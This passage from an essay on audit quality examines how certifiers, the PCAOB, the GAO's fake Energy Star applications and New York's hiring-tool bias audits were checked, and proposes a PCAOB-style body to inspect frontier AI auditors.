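NHBC's approvals also depended on those of the other organisations. It had long accepted another combustible insulation, Kingspan K15, relying on a BBA certificate. By late 2013 Lewis had told colleagues that they should not be accepting K15 in most of the tall buildings they approved. NHBC kept accepting it, partly because it expected council departments to approve K15 anyway on the basis of LABC's certificate. When a manager at LABC asked a colleague to justify that certificate, the colleague cited the BBA's, among other documents. A builder could cite approvals from all three organisations, but together they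 provided much less assurance than three separate assessments would have.

### Checks that go back to the work or the product

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of financial auditors, looks at individual audits as well as the procedures of the firms that do them. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board's inspectors choose audits of listed companies, read the auditors' working papers and question the people who did the work.

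Inspectors found that auditors had signed opinions without enough evidence to support them in 39% of the audits reviewed in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. All of these audits ended in a signed report, so anyone who read only the reports would have found it hard to tell which audits lacked evidence.

An auditor who fails to count the stock in a warehouse may still sign accurate accounts, so the figures do not mean that 39% of the accounts were wrong. The PCAOB also selects many audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better than those it inspects. Because the inspectors do not count the stock themselves, they can spot missing evidence more easily than evidence a company has convincingly faked.

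Some evidence suggests that the inspections improve audits. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audit companies listed in the US. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors in those countries with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. They knew that an inspector might review their files, much as the auditors in Gujarat knew that someone might repeat their measurements.

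A covert test can check an entire approval process at once. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that it had invented four companies and applied for Energy Star labels, the US government's mark for energy-efficient products, for 20 products that did not exist. It obtained labels for 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock and an "air cleaner" made from an electric heater with a feather duster and strips of flypaper attached. The programme rejected two products and had not responded about the other three.

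The GAO knew the right answer for every application, which an auditor of real products rarely does. Its test showed that almost anyone could get a label by making a false claim, but not how many real manufacturers had done so. The programme has since required a test at a recognised laboratory and a review by a certification body. Certification bodies must also retest a sample of the labelled products each year, so at least one of the added layers checks the product itself again.

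### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use some automated hiring tools to have had an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A common rule of thumb in US employment cases treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The New York law only requires employers to publish the ratios, so a tool with a very low ratio can still comply.

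Few employers seem to publish audits or notices to applicants. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if applying for jobs. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13.

Nobody can tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a manager's, so two companies could use the same software and correctly reach different answers about whether they need an audit. Some employers may also have posted their audits where the students did not find them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the absence of an audit is not evidence of a violation. It also gives employers a reason to publish nothing, since a posted audit with bad results could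 help someone sue them for discrimination.

The audits that employers do publish can also hide problems. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of them in *Auditing the Audits*. Most reported no results that would break the rule of thumb, but many of the tools could break it once the researchers allowed for applicants whose sex or race was unknown.

For example, an employer might know the sex of 800 applicants, 400 men and 400 women. The tool selects 50% of the men and 45% of the women, a comfortable ratio of 0.9. It also selects 20% of another 200 applicants who did not state their sex, but the published ratio leaves them out. If all 200 were women, the selection rate for women would fall to 37% and the ratio to 0.73.

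Finding the audits took Gerchick and colleagues hundreds of hours because they knew of no public collection kept by the city. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Later reviewers could not check whether a tool had become more biased.

The New York City department that enforces Local Law 144 reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work and reported at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the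 data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results.

The 17 violations are only potential, and several may involve the same company, so they do not show that half of the 32 companies broke the law. If all 17 were real, the city found about 6% of them at best, far below the 50% in the formula. The state's reviewers found the rest largely by reading the published audits more carefully, so a second reader can be very useful when the first did poorly. But neither the city nor the state needed to test a hiring tool to find these violations, so defects missing from the published audits probably stayed hidden.

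According to DLA Piper, the department had a formal workbook for reviewing cases and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither when assessing potential violations. It relied mainly on complaints, and 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department received very few complaints and had not checked whether its system was capturing them.

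The review was also limited because its 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, which excluded employers that had published nothing. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the comptroller disagreed. The department reviewed the 32 companies on its own initiative, so it evidently could do some checking without a complaint.

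The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including using more interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to investigate all the potential violations or to study why so few people complained, according to Timko and Schmidt.

A lack of resources may soon be a weaker excuse. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports plans to add 71 posts to the department's staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. The department also enforces rules on prices, subscriptions and wages, so only a few of the new staff may work on hiring tools. Even one or two specialists could ask employers for the data behind a sample of audits and recalculate the ratios, which is a more direct check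 than rereading the summaries.

### Who would inspect the AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This non-profit body would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good the auditors are.

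Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which such a body might inspect. These organisations might gain work if audits become more common, but the proposal would also create a regulator that could discipline them.

The source of funding also matters. UKAS depended on fees from the organisations it assessed. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory charge on listed companies and brokers, so an audit firm cannot reduce its budget by complaining. Donations from AI companies would be much easier to withdraw.

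Blind repeat audits would give the new body its strongest evidence. Their cost depends on how long an audit takes. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI uses six people for four months, or 24 person-months. Ten audits of that size in a year would need 20 full-time staff, and repeating two of them in full would need four more. If each person costs $500,000 a year, the repeats would cost $2 million, which is little for companies that develop frontier models.

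Finding the four people would be harder, because they would need to understand frontier models well enough to criticise another expert's judgement and have no ties to the developer or the first auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. UKAS required its staff to wait only two years before assessing a former employer, but the inquiry thought it unwise to let the former BBA employee examine the Grenfell certificate even after five. There are so few specialists in the field that even a two-year rule would exclude many of the best candidates.

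Having auditors check one another would solve the shortage, but firms that take turns reviewing each other have a reason to be lenient. Large US accounting firms reviewed each other's work before the PCAOB existed, and Deloitte gave a clean review to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, around the time that Enron collapsed. With only a handful of AI evaluators, each would soon be reviewed by one whose work it had judged.

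A second auditor can save time by repeating only part of the work. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be automated and reproducible where possible, which would let software rerun many of the tests. The second auditor could then concentrate on judgements, such as whether the first auditor should have asked for more records or accepted a manager's explanation.

Both auditors may agree and be wrong if the developer hides a failed test from them, as Arconic hid one from the BBA. Brundage and colleagues say that only an audit at the highest of their four levels could rule out serious deception by the developer, and they do not consider the top two levels feasible yet. For now, the new body would be better at catching careless or lenient auditors than dishonest developers.

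Covert tests would use fewer experts than repeat audits, because the body could prepare one model with a planted fault and send it to every accredited auditor. It could also test its own accreditation scheme by applying as an invented audit firm with an impressive manual but no competent staff.
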